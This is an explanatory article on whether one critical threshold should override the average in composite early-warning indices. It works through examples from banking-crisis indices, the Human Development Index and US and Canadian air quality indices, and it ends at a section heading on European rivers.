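# Whether one critical threshold should override the average in composite early-warning indices

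## What a composite early-warning index does and where the dispute lies

A composite early-warning index combines several measurements of danger into one number or level, which people use to decide whether to raise an alarm. Hospital staff build one from a patient's pulse, breathing and blood pressure. Central banks use credit growth and house prices, and relief agencies use rainfall, food prices and fighting. People who monitor the risks of AI systems have begun to build similar dashboards.

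Each measurement in the index is an indicator, and the formula that combines the indicators is the aggregation rule. If the rule takes an average, the index can stay low even when one indicator reaches a critical level, because the others are normal. The rule can instead raise an alarm whenever any indicator crosses its critical threshold, the level that counts as serious whatever the others show. Normal readings then can't mask a critical one, but each added indicator is another possible source of false alarms. Designers disagree about which problem is worse, and in particular about whether one critical threshold should override the average.

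### From indicators to a response

The usual manual for building composite indices is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD wrote with the European Commission's research centre. It lists ten steps, from a theory of what is being measured to the graphics. A warning index needs most of them, plus an alarm level and a response, which are not on the list.

Koponen (2024), in *Constructing a composite indicator to assess cyclical systemic risks*, built a composite index at the Bank of Finland to warn of banking crises. Koponen chose nine indicators from the set that Finnish supervisors already watch, including the growth of private credit, debt payments relative to income, house prices relative to consumer prices, and the current account (roughly, the country's balance of trade and income with the rest of the world). Koponen used interest rates in place of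 banks' lending margins, because data on margins went back only to 2003. The index also omits the strength of bank balance sheets, because too few countries had the data, so no aggregation rule could take that indicator into account.

The nine indicators come in different units, so the next step is normalisation, which puts them on a common scale. Koponen subtracts each indicator's median and divides by its standard deviation, so a reading of 1 means one standard deviation above the median. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* describes a common alternative, min-max scaling, which subtracts the lowest value in the data, divides by the range and multiplies by 100, so that every indicator runs from 0 to 100. The World Bank's Compound Risk Monitor, an alert system for countries, ties its scale to levels that experts regard as high risk,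 as its team explains in *Methodology*.

How an indicator is rescaled determines what a high score means. A score at the top of the World Bank's scale usually means that experts consider the level dangerous, whereas the top score on a min-max scale means only that no case in the data was worse. The pocket guide suggests lowering extreme values to the next highest score so that they don't become accidental benchmarks. This is sensible for comparing countries, but less so when the extreme value is what the index is meant to detect.

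The next step is to set the weights. Koponen ran a regression to find which indicators had best identified the periods before past crises, scaled the results to add up to 100%, and gave no indicator less than 5%. Debt payments received 29% and the current account 20%. Many index builders use equal weights or ask experts. The OECD handbook describes a long-running dispute over this step. Some people would choose a good set of indicators and not combine them, because they consider the weights arbitrary. Their objection applies to any weighted index, with or without an override.

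Aggregation then combines the weighted readings into the index. Koponen adds them up, which amounts to a weighted average, so a good reading on one indicator can offset a bad reading on another. This is called compensability. The Compound Risk Monitor typically takes the highest reading within each of its six groups of indicators, such as food security or conflict, so one indicator past its high-risk level is enough to flag the group.

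Somebody also has to draw the alarm line. Koponen's sits at 0.593 on the index's own scale, and the method for finding it is to try thresholds and keep the one with the lowest loss:

$$L = \theta \cdot (\text{share of danger periods missed}) + (1-\theta)\cdot(\text{share of quiet periods with an alarm})$$

θ measures how much the user minds a miss compared with a false alarm. Koponen sets it at 0.5, which gives the two shares equal weight.

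*Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025), by Taggart and Wilke of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, describes a warning scheme for heavy rain in Sydney that runs from nil through yellow and orange to red. The forecaster estimates the chance that a day's rain will exceed 100, 150 and 200 millimetres, looks up the warning level for each amount, and issues the highest. Taggart and Wilke want the rule written down beforehand, because otherwise two forecasters with the same rain forecast may issue different warnings, and nobody can check afterwards how well the service did.

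A written rule can still give the wrong warning level. In one version that has drawn criticism, the forecaster gives separate chances for moderate, severe and extreme rain, and a warning requires at least one of them to reach 10%. A 9% chance of each therefore brings no warning, although the chance of at least moderate rain is 27%. An 11% chance of moderate rain, with no chance of anything worse, brings a yellow warning.

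The last step is the response. The UN's disaster-reduction office includes "timely action" in its definition of an early warning system, which CTCN (2026), a climate-technology network, quotes in its workshop slides. Some responses demand far more than others. According to the Compound Risk Monitor's *Introduction*, a score for emerging threats can prompt World Bank staff to think about what else might go wrong with a project. Finnish supervisors use their indicators to help decide whether banks must hold more capital. A false alarm at the World Bank wastes some staff time, while one in a banking system may tie up a good deal of money.

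### Counting the errors

Koponen's index has a full set of counts, in which each unit is one quarter in one country. A quarter is classed as a danger period if a banking crisis began between 5 and 12 quarters later.

| | Danger period | Quiet period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 41 | 77 (false alarms) | 118 |
| No alarm | 39 (missed) | 613 | 652 |
| Total | 80 | 690 | 770 |

A false alarm is an alarm with no harmful event after it. A missed event is a harmful event with no alarm before it. Sensitivity is the share of danger periods in which the alarm went off, here 41 of 80, or 51%. Specificity is the share of quiet periods in which it stayed off, here 613 of 690, or 89%. Newcastle University's *Contingency Table* page about flood forecasts uses the term "probability of detection" for sensitivity, and *Evaluating EWIs* (2018), a note from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS),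 which serves central banks, uses "prediction rate".

In the table, an alarm 13 quarters before a crisis counts as false because it came too early. The 39 missed quarters do not represent 39 missed crises, since one crisis can supply up to eight danger quarters. An index that stayed low in three of them and crossed the threshold in the other five still gave warning. Koponen also set the weights and the threshold on the same data that produced these counts, which usually makes an index look more accurate than it is. The effect looks small here, because a version that normalised each quarter using only data up to that date had 38 correct alarms and 57 false ones.

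"The percentage of false alarms" can mean two things. The 77 false alarms are 11% of the 690 quiet quarters, which EUMeTrain's *False Alarm Ratio (FAR), Post AGreement (PAG) and False alarm rate (F)*, a training page for weather forecasters, calls the false alarm rate. They are also 65% of the 118 alarms. Koponen reports a "noise-to-signal ratio" of 0.218 and explains it in terms of how many of all signals are false, so a reader could easily conclude that one alarm in five was wrong. But the paper's formula divides the 11% by the sensitivity of 51%, and by the table's own conventions about two alarms in three were wrong.

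Raising an indicator's alarm threshold reduces false alarms but increases the risk of missing a crisis. The BIS note illustrates this with a single British indicator, the gap between the ratio of credit to GDP and its trend. A threshold of 9 catches both crises in the data, those of 1991 and 2007, but also produces some false alarms. Raising it above 9 reduces the false alarms, but above 11.5 the indicator no longer warns of the 2007 crisis. Lowering it below 9 only adds false alarms, because the data contain no other crises. Two crises are very little data for setting a threshold, and most warning systems have a similar problem because the events they are meant to predict are rare.

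### Ranking and alarm

Some composite indices rank things, such as countries by technological achievement, firms by safety practices, or AI models by ability. Others signal whether to act now. The OECD handbook covers indices that compare and rank countries. It excludes the composite indices that economists use to spot turns in the business cycle, because the statistics behind them are very different. Much of the standard advice on aggregation therefore comes from work on rankings and may not apply to early-warning indices.

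One reason is that a ranking is relative. If every country gets worse by the same amount, the ranking is still correct, but an alarm may need to go off everywhere. Suppose a country reads 50 on an indicator whose readings across all countries run from 0 to 80. Under min-max scaling, its normalised score is 62.5. The next year, the worst country goes from 80 to 100, and the first country's score falls to 50, although its reading and the order of countries on that indicator haven't changed. If the alarm line was at 60, the first country has dropped below it only because another country got worse.

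A ranking also has to distinguish between countries all along the scale. An average helps with this because every indicator affects it. The highest reading works poorly because a country with one indicator at the maximum ties with a country that has six there. That tie may not matter for an alarm, provided that one indicator at the maximum is reason enough to act. Because the World Bank's monitor works by flags, *Methodology* warns users against like-for-like rankings of countries. Yet the same document later recommends an "overall" score, which can be a geometric mean, partly because it allows countries to be "directly compared like-for-like", which suggests that the two uses are hard to keep separate.

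INFORM, a partnership of donors, UN bodies and other agencies that analyses crisis risk, has separate products for ranking countries and for warning of change. Its Risk Index measures how prone a country is to crisis because of its underlying conditions. INFORM Warning, still in beta, is designed to track how risks change over the next 1 to 12 months. But in the user guide, Poljansek, Thow and colleagues (2026) present the warning levels as a way to compare countries and decide which to prioritise for funding, which is also a form of ranking. Anyone choosing an aggregation rule for such a system has to ask which use should take priority when the two conflict.

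### Two dashboards

An example index has five equally weighted indicators, each running from 0 to 100, where higher means more danger. The alarm line for the average is 60, and the critical threshold for any one indicator is 90.

| | Readings | Mean | Indicators past 90 | Alarm under averaging | Alarm under a single-breach rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard A | 20, 20, 20, 20, 95 | 35 | 1 | No | Yes |
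| Dashboard B | 62, 62, 62, 62, 62 | 62 | 0 | Yes | No |

Averaging triggers an alarm only for B, while a single-breach rule triggers one only for A. Their ranking would also depend on the method, with B more dangerous by its mean and A by its highest reading.

The question is whether Dashboard A should raise an alarm and, if so, whether the alarm should be at the same level as B's, a higher one, or a lower one that only sends somebody to look. The ten numbers in the table aren't enough to decide this, so we also have to ask what other information we would need.

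Much depends on whether the harm can occur through what the fifth indicator measures alone, or only if the other four indicators rise as well. A reading of 95 could also come from a faulty sensor or a badly run test, so it would help to know how often this indicator has passed 90 when nothing was wrong. It would help equally to know whether experts tied the threshold of 90 to actual harm or it just falls near the top of past data.

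The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common the harm is. Peter Sarlin, in a working paper for the European Central Bank, proposes a way of scoring warning systems that accounts for this frequency and for the user's preference between the two errors. In Koponen's data, about one quarter in ten was a danger period, and about one alarm in three was correct. If only one period in a hundred were dangerous, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, 1,000 periods would include ten dangerous ones, of which the index would catch about five. It would also give false alarms in about 110 of the 990 quiet periods, so only about one alarm in 23 would be correct.

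One would also need to know how much harm each error does. Koponen notes that a missed crisis can do more harm than a false signal, which would favor a θ above 0.5, but also found that raising θ above 0.55 produced more false alarms. According to the BIS note, nobody knows how policymakers weigh the two errors, so it follows a convention of considering only thresholds that catch at least two thirds of crises and choosing the one with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio. The harm also depends on the response to an alarm. The people who run the system can tolerate a great many false alarms if an alarm for A means that one analyst spends a morning checking the fifth indicator, but not if it means evacuating a town.

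## How far low readings can offset a high one

Dashboard A has four readings of 20 and one of 95, so its average is 35. If the fifth indicator rose to 100, the top of its scale, the average would reach only 36, still below the alarm line of 60. While the other four stay at 20, no reading on the fifth can set off the alarm, however serious experts consider it.

The extent to which low readings can offset a high one, called compensability, depends on how the index combines its indicators. An average allows full compensability, because falls in other indicators can cancel a rise in any one of them at a constant rate. If the index is the highest reading, the lower readings have no effect. Many rules lie between these two, so that low readings still offset a high one, but less as the high one rises.

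### Weights as rates of exchange

Munda and Nardo (2005) argue in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, a paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), that weights can't measure importance in a linear index, which adds up weighted readings. Most index builders do treat weights as measures of importance, so giving an important indicator more weight can seem an obvious way to keep low readings on other indicators from offsetting a high reading on that one.

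The proof is short. Suppose the reading $x_j$ rises by one unit, and ask how far another reading, $x_r$, has to fall to bring the index back to where it was. Call that amount $S$. The rise adds $w_j$ to the index and the fall takes off $w_r S$, so the two cancel when

$$S = \frac{w_j}{w_r}$$

For other smooth formulas, $S$ is approximately the ratio of the index's two slopes, $(\partial I/\partial x_j)/(\partial I/\partial x_r)$, which usually depends on the readings. In a linear index, the ratio is constant. Koponen's banking index gives debt payments a weight of 29% and the current account 20%, so an improvement of 1.45 standard deviations in the current account cancels a rise of one standard deviation in debt payments, whether debt payments are ordinary or the worst on record.

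The rate at which one indicator offsets another also depends on their units. Munda and Nardo imagine a sustainability index whose builder decides that 100 million euros of GDP make up for losing one percentage point of protected species. If the builder switches to GDP per head, the same judgement might become 100 euros per head for one percentage point. The weight on GDP then has to rise enormously, even though the builder considers GDP no more important than before.

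Low readings can still offset a high one after normalisation, and the improvement needed can change even when the weights don't. If a new worst case widens an indicator's min-max range from 80 to 100 units, each unit counts for a fifth less, so a fifth less improvement in the other indicators offsets a given rise in that one.

On dashboard A, the fifth indicator would need about 53% of the total weight to bring the index to 60. If the readings were reversed, with the fifth at 20 and the other four at 95, the same weights would give an index of 55 and no alarm, even though four of the five indicators were past their critical thresholds. Extra weight makes the index more sensitive to one indicator at every level, including levels that cause no concern, and less sensitive to all the others.

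If an index stays linear, Munda and Nardo recommend a different way to set its weights. An expert compares two cases that differ on only two indicators and adjusts one reading until the cases seem equally bad, which fixes the ratio of those indicators' weights. In a five-indicator index, four such comparisons fix all the weights, given that they must add up to 1. Munda and Nardo admit that this is much harder than asking people what is important, and that it doesn't work if the readings are uncertain.

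The exercise would be useful for a warning index even if it failed to produce weights. An expert might agree that a five-point fall in another indicator makes up for a rise from 30 to 35 in the fifth, but reject the same trade-off for a rise from 90 to 95. No set of weights in a linear index can represent both answers. The index would need a different formula, in which the trade-off changes with the reading.

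Another strong assumption behind a linear index is that the rate of exchange between two indicators doesn't depend on the other indicators. The OECD handbook gives a counterexample from ecology, in which four acidifying pollutants together harm plants much more than the sum of their separate effects. In such a case, the average would understate the danger of several raised readings at once. This concern applies more to dashboard B, with its five readings of 62, than to dashboard A.

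### Power means

The power mean is a family of formulas in which one number, $p$, controls how much the low readings can offset:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{x_1^p + x_2^p + \dots + x_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

The formula raises each reading to the power $p$, averages the results, and takes the $p$-th root to return to the original scale. With $p=1$, this is the ordinary mean. With $p=2$, dashboard A's readings of 20 become 400 each and its 95 becomes 9,025. The average of the five squares is 2,125, whose square root is about 46. Higher values of $p$ enlarge the highest reading still more relative to the others.

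| p | Dashboard A | Dashboard B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 62 |
| 2 | 46 | 62 |
| 3 | 56 | 62 |
| 4 | 64 | 62 |
| 10 | 81 | 62 |
| Limit (the highest reading) | 95 | 62 |

Dashboard B's score stays the same as $p$ increases, because any mean of five equal readings equals that reading. Dashboard A's score rises past the alarm line of 60 between $p=3$ and $p=4$, and exceeds B's at a slightly higher $p$.

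With equal weights, the rate of exchange between two readings is $(x_j/x_r)^{p-1}$. On dashboard A, the fifth indicator reads 95 and the other four read 20, a ratio of 4.75. At $p=2$, one of the low indicators would have to fall by nearly five points to offset a one-point rise in the fifth. At $p=4$, it would have to fall by about 107 points, but it can fall by only 20. Even if all four low indicators fell to zero, the index at $p=4$ would stay above 63.

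In effect, the power mean gives each indicator a critical threshold that depends on the other readings. At $p=4$, the fifth indicator sets off the alarm at about 89.5 when the other four are at 20, almost the same as the fixed critical threshold of 90 in the example. When the other four are at 50, it sets off the alarm at about 79. This seems reasonable if a high reading deserves more attention when the others are also somewhat raised.

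Choosing $p$ is difficult. Two builders who pick 3 and 4 will disagree about whether dashboard A is an emergency, and neither number corresponds to anything an expert on the danger would recognise. The right value also depends on how many indicators there are. Adding five more indicators to dashboard A, all reading 20, lowers the index at $p=4$ from 64 to 54 and silences the alarm, even though none of the original readings has changed. A fixed critical threshold doesn't depend on the number of indicators, and it is much easier to explain to the person who has to respond.

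### The geometric mean and the direction of the scale

Guidance on composite indices often recommends the geometric mean for limiting compensability. It is the $n$-th root of the product of the $n$ readings, and the limit of the power mean as $p$ approaches zero. The OECD handbook compares two countries that both have an arithmetic mean of 6, one scoring 21, 1, 1 and 1 and the other 6, 6, 6 and 6. The geometric mean is still 6 for the second country but only 2.14 for the first, because one high score no longer makes up for three low ones.

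This works because low values pull the geometric mean down sharply, and in that example low values are bad. On a warning index, they are usually good. If the same four numbers were danger readings, their geometric mean would be a reassuring 2.14 despite one alarming reading of 21. On dashboard A, the geometric mean is about 27, compared with 35 for the ordinary mean. Using it to stop low readings from offsetting a critical one would therefore make the problem worse.

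The remedy is to reverse the scale before taking the geometric mean. Subtracting each of dashboard A's readings from 100 gives safety scores of 80, 80, 80, 80 and 5. Their geometric mean is about 46, and subtracting that from 100 gives a risk of about 54. This is well above the arithmetic mean of 35, but still below the alarm line.

Reversed in this way, the geometric mean reacts sharply near the top of the danger scale. If the other four indicators are at 20, the index passes 60 when the fifth reaches 97.5 and is about 67 when it reaches 99. When the fifth reaches 100, the index jumps to 100, whatever the other readings are. The index therefore contains a sort of override, with its threshold wherever the builder ended the scale. That threshold is easier to defend if experts chose it than if it is only the worst case in past data.

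The INFORM Risk Index scores indicators from 0 to 10, with 10 the most dangerous, and uses geometric means both with and without reversing the scores first. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek (2024), in *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index*, explain that the developers reverse the scores, take a geometric mean and then reverse the result to emphasise the higher risks in the data. In simplified form, a country with 9 for natural hazards and 1 for human ones would get 7 this way, compared with 5 from an ordinary average and 3 from a geometric mean without the reversal.

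At the top level, INFORM combines three dimensions, and there JRC's *INFORM Risk Methodology* multiplies the danger scores directly:

$$\text{Risk} = (\text{hazard and exposure})^{1/3} \times (\text{vulnerability})^{1/3} \times (\text{lack of coping capacity})^{1/3}$$

If the score for hazard, vulnerability or lack of coping capacity is zero, the risk is zero. The page's example is tropical cyclones. There is no risk where cyclones never come or nobody lives, and in theory none where people are not vulnerable at all or the country can cope perfectly. A country scoring 9 on hazard and 1 on each of the others gets a risk score of about 2.1, while its ordinary average would be 3.7.

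A low reading should pull the index down when the harm requires all the factors together. For example, a hazard can't cause a disaster where there is nobody to hurt. But when each indicator signals a separate danger, as with INFORM's different kinds of hazard, a low reading on one doesn't reduce the danger from another. A formula can't determine which of these two cases dashboard A's five indicators resemble.

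In practice, a single wrongly low score can also distort an index that multiplies danger scores, just as a single wrongly high one can distort an index that takes the highest reading. If someone enters a zero for vulnerability because the data are missing, the index shows no risk, even during hurricane season.

Lagüera González and Smallenbroek tested INFORM's scores and risk categories against other aggregation formulas and weights, and found them robust. That result covers 191 countries as a group. A lopsided profile can still score very differently under another method, as the example of 9, 1 and 1 shows, and supporters and opponents of an override disagree about such profiles.

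### What happened when the Human Development Index changed its formula

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) made a well-known switch between the two means in 2010. Its Human Development Index scores countries on life expectancy, schooling and income, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, sets the two formulas side by side:

$$H_{old} = \tfrac{1}{3}(I_{LE} + I_S + I_Y) \qquad H_{new} = I_{LE}^{1/3} \times I_S^{1/3} \times I_Y^{1/3}$$

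High scores are good in this index, so the geometric mean penalizes poor results more than an arithmetic mean would, as its users intend. The index still uses the geometric mean, according to UNDP's *Technical Notes* (2025).

Francisco Rodríguez, who was head of research at the office that produces the index, defended the change in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*. He argued that health should matter more in a country that has just gone through an HIV epidemic than it did before, and that the old formula did not allow this. By the same reasoning, an indicator in a warning index should matter more when it is close to disaster than when it was normal.

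Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated how much extra income would keep a country's index constant under the new formula if life expectancy fell by one year. The amount was 51 cents per person per year in Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the data, and about 9,000 dollars in the richest countries. These amounts differed by a factor of more than 17,000, although average incomes differed by a factor of only 460. A policy that shortened life expectancy in Zimbabwe by a year but raised annual income by 52 cents per person would therefore have raised the country's index.

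Under a geometric mean with equal weights, the rate at which one component offsets another is the ratio of their scores, so a change in the weakest component has the most effect. Zimbabwe's weakest component in the Human Development Index was income, with a score close to zero, so a tiny improvement in it could offset a large loss elsewhere. The index also uses the logarithm of income, so an extra dollar raises a poor country's income score much more than a rich country's. Ravallion found that the switch to a geometric mean lowered the index's implied value of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries. The formula gave the weakest dimension more influence, as its designers intended, but the resulting valuations looked absurd.

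Rodríguez had already answered this criticism, which two other economists had taken from a working paper by Ravallion. He argued that the index measures people's capabilities, not their welfare, so the figures should not be read as prices of life. The gap is so large because income does a lot for capabilities in a poor country and almost nothing in a rich one. He also pointed out that the new formula lowered Africa's average score only from 64.1% of the world average to 62.3%.

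In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), from New York University's Development Research Institute, Ravallion replied that the revision was sizeable for countries with low scores, and that the designers should go back and think about the trade-offs. His *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012) adds that the new formula values extra schooling at many times its economic return, and proposes an alternative index. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* compares the two approaches and finds that indices of the kind Ravallion favours have more sensible trade-offs, but that the Human Development Index produces more sensible rankings.

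Rodríguez's defence explains why the rate should vary between rich and poor countries, but it does less to justify a rate of 51 cents. Ravallion's figures are persuasive because anyone can judge them without knowing the formula. The builder of a warning index can apply the same test by taking a few extreme sets of readings, calculating how much improvement elsewhere would offset one more point on the worst indicator, and asking the index's users whether they accept the answer.

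### Penalties, pairwise comparisons and vetoes

Some methods keep the average and correct it for imbalance. The best known is the Mazziotta-Pareto index, named after two Italian statisticians. It starts from the mean $M$ of a case's readings and their standard deviation $S$, which measures how far apart they are. Where high readings are bad, the index is

$$M + \frac{S^2}{M}$$

Where high readings are good, the correction is subtracted instead. Either way, an uneven profile scores worse than an even one with the same mean. Dashboard B has no spread, so its index stays at 62. Dashboard A has a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of 30, so the correction is 900/35, or about 26, and the index comes to about 61, just enough for an alarm.

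However, on this scale the formula can raise the index when indicators improve. Suppose dashboard A's four quiet indicators improve from 20 to 10. The mean falls to 27, but the readings are now further apart, and the index rises from 61 to about 70. This happens because lowering a reading raises the index whenever that reading is below half the index's value.

This doesn't normally happen when people use the method as its inventors intended, on readings rescaled to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Nearly all readings then lie between 70 and 130, so almost none is below half the index. But the penalty is also small on this scale. Readings of 95, 95, 95, 95 and 125 have a mean of 101, and the penalty adds only about 1.4. The method suits rankings of broadly similar regions better than alarms about extreme readings.

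Other methods compare cases in pairs instead of averaging. For each pair, the analyst adds up the weights of the indicators on which one case is worse than the other. Munda (2012), in *Beyond GDP*, recommends a rule of this type, which then chooses the overall ranking that agrees best with all the pairwise results. Because the size of each difference doesn't count, a weight here measures an indicator's importance, like the number of votes it has.

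The effect on rankings can be large. Munda reports that when the 2005 Environmental Sustainability Index team tried this rule on 146 countries in place of a linear average, 43 moved by more than ten places. Indonesia, which did very badly on some indicators, fell from 75th to 114th, while Azerbaijan, with less extreme readings, rose from 99th to 61st.

Although people call these pairwise methods non-compensatory, they don't solve the problem with dashboard A. B is worse on four of the five indicators, so with equal weights it ranks as more dangerous by 0.8 to 0.2, whether A's fifth reading is 63 or 100. The ordinary mean at least changes slightly between those two readings. A pairwise rule stops a very large advantage on one indicator from offsetting several small disadvantages, but it also stops one very large danger from outweighing several small ones.

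ELECTRE, a family of pairwise methods that the French researcher Bernard Roy began to develop in the 1960s, limits this offsetting with a veto threshold. Case B counts as at least as dangerous as case A only if indicators with enough of the total weight support the claim and no single indicator contradicts it by more than the threshold. With a veto threshold of 30 points, the claim fails even though four indicators support it, because A's fifth reading of 95 exceeds B's 62 by 33. The reverse claim, that A is at least as dangerous as B, also fails because only one indicator supports it. The method therefore leaves the two cases unranked, which may reflect the evidence accurately but doesn't settle which to deal with first.

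For an alarm, the analyst can instead compare each dashboard with a fixed profile, such as 60 on every indicator. Dashboard A is safer than the profile on four indicators. But with a veto threshold of 30, any reading above 90 prevents the analyst from concluding that the dashboard as a whole is at least as safe as the profile. This is very close to an override with a critical threshold of 90, but it also lets the analyst choose the consequence, since refusing to declare a dashboard safe need not mean declaring an emergency.

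### The handbook's advice on choosing

The OECD handbook's chapter on aggregation, based on material from Munda, advises builders to decide first whether one indicator should offset another. If it should, and the indicators share a unit of measurement, adding them up is suitable. To limit offsetting without ruling it out, the handbook suggests the geometric mean. If the goals are equally legitimate and none can stand in for another, as with economic growth and social cohesion, neither adding nor the geometric mean is suitable, and the handbook suggests pairwise methods.

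It also argues that the geometric mean gives countries a better incentive. The country that scored 21, 1, 1 and 1 would raise its composite by 19% if it improved one of its low scores from 1 to 2, while the country with four sixes would gain only 4% from a one-point improvement. This incentive matters for a warning index only if the readings measure something people can change and those people care about the score, so it doesn't apply to rainfall.

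The choice of method changes rankings even among fairly ordinary cases. The handbook ranks 23 countries by technological achievement, with equal weights throughout. South Korea comes fifth with a linear average, ninth with the pairwise method and sixteenth with the geometric mean. Belgium comes fourteenth, seventeenth and ninth respectively. The handbook therefore recommends that builders try several methods, report how far the results differ, and explain their choice.

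Part of this advice applies to alarms. The builder of a warning index should decide which offsets are acceptable before picking a formula, and should test more than one formula. But the recommended pairwise methods suit alarms poorly. They need a set of cases to rank, so a nurse with one patient cannot use them. They also get slow as the set grows, because even ten countries can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways. And they discard the size of each reading, which is needed to tell whether it has crossed a critical threshold.

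The handbook also warns against letting any indicator become what the economist Kenneth Arrow called a dictator, which decides the result by itself. Arrow proved that any voting rule that meets a short list of reasonable conditions must have a dictator, and the same holds for combining the rankings that different indicators give. For pairwise methods, the handbook therefore advises giving no indicator more than half of the total weight. An override deliberately departs from that advice, but only for readings past the critical threshold, since below it the indicator counts only as much as its weight allows.

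## Rules that let a single indicator set the result

Several long-running warning and classification systems let one indicator decide the result in at least some cases. Their rules for doing this differ, but most are of a few related types.

| Rule | When it raises the alarm or level | A system that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Worst indicator sets the level | Each indicator has its own level, and the index takes the highest | US Air Quality Index |
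| Any one criterion is enough | The case meets at least one criterion | IUCN Red List of threatened species |
| Mixed rule | The aggregate passes its line, or one indicator passes its critical threshold | British Columbia's air index |
| At least *k* of *n* | At least *k* of the *n* indicators pass their thresholds | The Red List's test for species with small ranges |
| All together | Every indicator passes its threshold | IPC famine classification |
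| Penalty or cap | One breach worsens the score by a set amount, or stops it from being better than a set level | Water chemistry in the EU's rating of rivers |

The first two rules are the same if there is only one alarm threshold, because the highest reading crosses it exactly when at least one reading does. They differ when there are several levels, or when a criterion has several conditions, as the Red List's criteria do.

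A *k*-of-*n* rule raises an alarm when at least *k* of the *n* indicators pass their thresholds, so "any one" means *k* = 1 and "all together" means *k* = *n*. Raising *k* never adds alarms, but it can remove both false and correct ones. Dashboard A raises an alarm at *k* = 1 but not at *k* = 2, and dashboard B doesn't raise one at any *k*. The mixed rule raises an alarm for both. Hospitals use a mixed rule for patients' vital signs, while some banking-crisis systems raise an alarm only when two indicators pass their thresholds at the same time.

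A penalty added to the mean can fail to keep the alarm on while one reading is still critical. If a reading above 90 adds 30 points, dashboard A goes from 35 to 65 and the alarm goes off. But if the four low readings then fall from 20 to 10, the total drops to 57 and the alarm stops, although the fifth reading is still 95. Some combined AI indices use penalties of this sort. A rule that raises the index to at least 65 whenever a reading is above 90 would keep the alarm on.

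### The highest pollutant or the sum of pollutants

The US Air Quality Index covers ozone, carbon monoxide, sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide and two sizes of airborne particle. The smaller size, PM2.5, consists of particles up to 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across, which can get deep into the lungs. The method is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix G to Part 58*. For each pollutant, a table lists breakpoints, which are concentrations that correspond to fixed values of the index. Between two breakpoints the index rises in a straight line:

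$$I = \frac{I_{hi}-I_{lo}}{B_{hi}-B_{lo}}\,(C-B_{lo})+I_{lo}$$

$C$ is the measured concentration, $B_{lo}$ and $B_{hi}$ are the breakpoints on either side of it, and $I_{lo}$ and $I_{hi}$ are the index values at those breakpoints. For example, 80 micrograms of PM2.5 per cubic metre lies between the breakpoints of 55.5 and 125.4, which correspond to 151 and 200. The formula gives 168, which is in the "Unhealthy" band. The agency calculates a value for every pollutant, using the highest concentration at any monitor in the area, and reports the highest result. One pollutant at one monitor can therefore set the level for a whole city.

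Canada replaced an index of this type in 2007 with the Air Quality Health Index, which adds up risks. Its formula, as Taylor (2018), in *The Air Quality Health Index (AQHI) and the AQHI-Plus*, gives it, is

$$\frac{10}{10.4}\times 100\left[(e^{0.000871\,NO_2}-1)+(e^{0.000537\,O_3}-1)+(e^{0.000487\,PM_{2.5}}-1)\right]$$

Each bracketed term in the Air Quality Health Index formula estimates how much one pollutant raises daily deaths, using data from large Canadian cities. The formula uses three-hour averages, with the two gases measured in parts per billion. Values of 7 to 10 mean high risk, and values above 10 mean very high risk. For most communities, the published value is also an average across monitoring stations, because people move around during the day, according to the Government of Canada's *About the Air Quality Health Index (AQHI)*.

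Two hypothetical days show how much the methods' results can differ. Readings stay constant throughout each day, so the different averaging periods don't matter, and other pollutants are negligible.

| | Smoky day in a small town | Smoggy day in a city |
|---|---|---|
| PM2.5 (micrograms per cubic metre) | 80 | 30 |
| Ozone (parts per billion) | 20 | 65 |
| Nitrogen dioxide (parts per billion) | 5 | 45 |
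| US index | 168, unhealthy | 90, moderate |
| Canadian three-pollutant index | 5, moderate risk | 9, high risk |
| Canadian index with British Columbia's override | 8, high risk | 9, high risk |

The smoky day is worse than the smoggy day on the US index but better on the Canadian one. The smoky day resembles dashboard A, and the smoggy day resembles dashboard B.

Because the Canadian formula is a sum, a pollutant that is absent adds nothing to the total but doesn't lower it, as it would lower an average. A single pollutant can still have difficulty raising the index on its own. If the air contained no ozone or nitrogen dioxide, PM2.5 would have to reach about 134 before the index rounded to 7, the bottom of the high-risk band. At that concentration, the US index would be above 200, or "Very Unhealthy".

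Taylor, a meteorologist with the provincial government, writes that residents of small towns in British Columbia complained that the index failed to reflect the risk from smoke, and explains that its weight on PM2.5 came from big cities. The province tried a first correction in 2016. After the very smoky summer of 2017, it switched to a simpler one, which divides the last hour's PM2.5 by 10 and rounds up. The published index is the greater of this number and the three-pollutant value. The province adopted the rule in March 2021 after a pilot and now applies it all year.

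With the override, PM2.5 puts the index in the high-risk band at just over 60, less than half the level it previously needed to do so on its own. The evidence for the change is good but a little mixed. When researchers compared the formulas over the wildfire seasons of 2010 to 2017, PM2.5 alone gave the best fit to asthma visits and prescriptions, while the three-pollutant index gave a better fit to deaths and to doctor visits for heart and circulatory problems. The province chose the formula that suited the people most sensitive to smoke and kept using the other alongside it.

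The US rule has the opposite weakness. *Evaluating the U.S. Air Quality Index as a risk communication tool* describes the index as essentially a single-pollutant index, since the other pollutants have no effect on the reported number. China's index also uses only the worst pollutant. *Toward healthy air quality under CMIP6 scenarios* projects that, under a low-emissions scenario, the Chinese index will reach one of the World Health Organization's interim targets around the 2040s. An index that adds up the health risks reaches it about ten years later, because it counts the combined harm from particles and ozone.

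Adding up risks requires knowing how large each one is, which is harder than comparing each pollutant with a legal limit. Public Health Ontario pointed out that the older index, which was set by the highest pollutant, took its categories from air quality standards or mathematical extrapolation, with little evidence of how the index related to health effects. The Canadian formula has that evidence, but mainly for city air, and its weights were derived from conditions that did not include wildfire smoke.

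### "One out, all out" in European rivers

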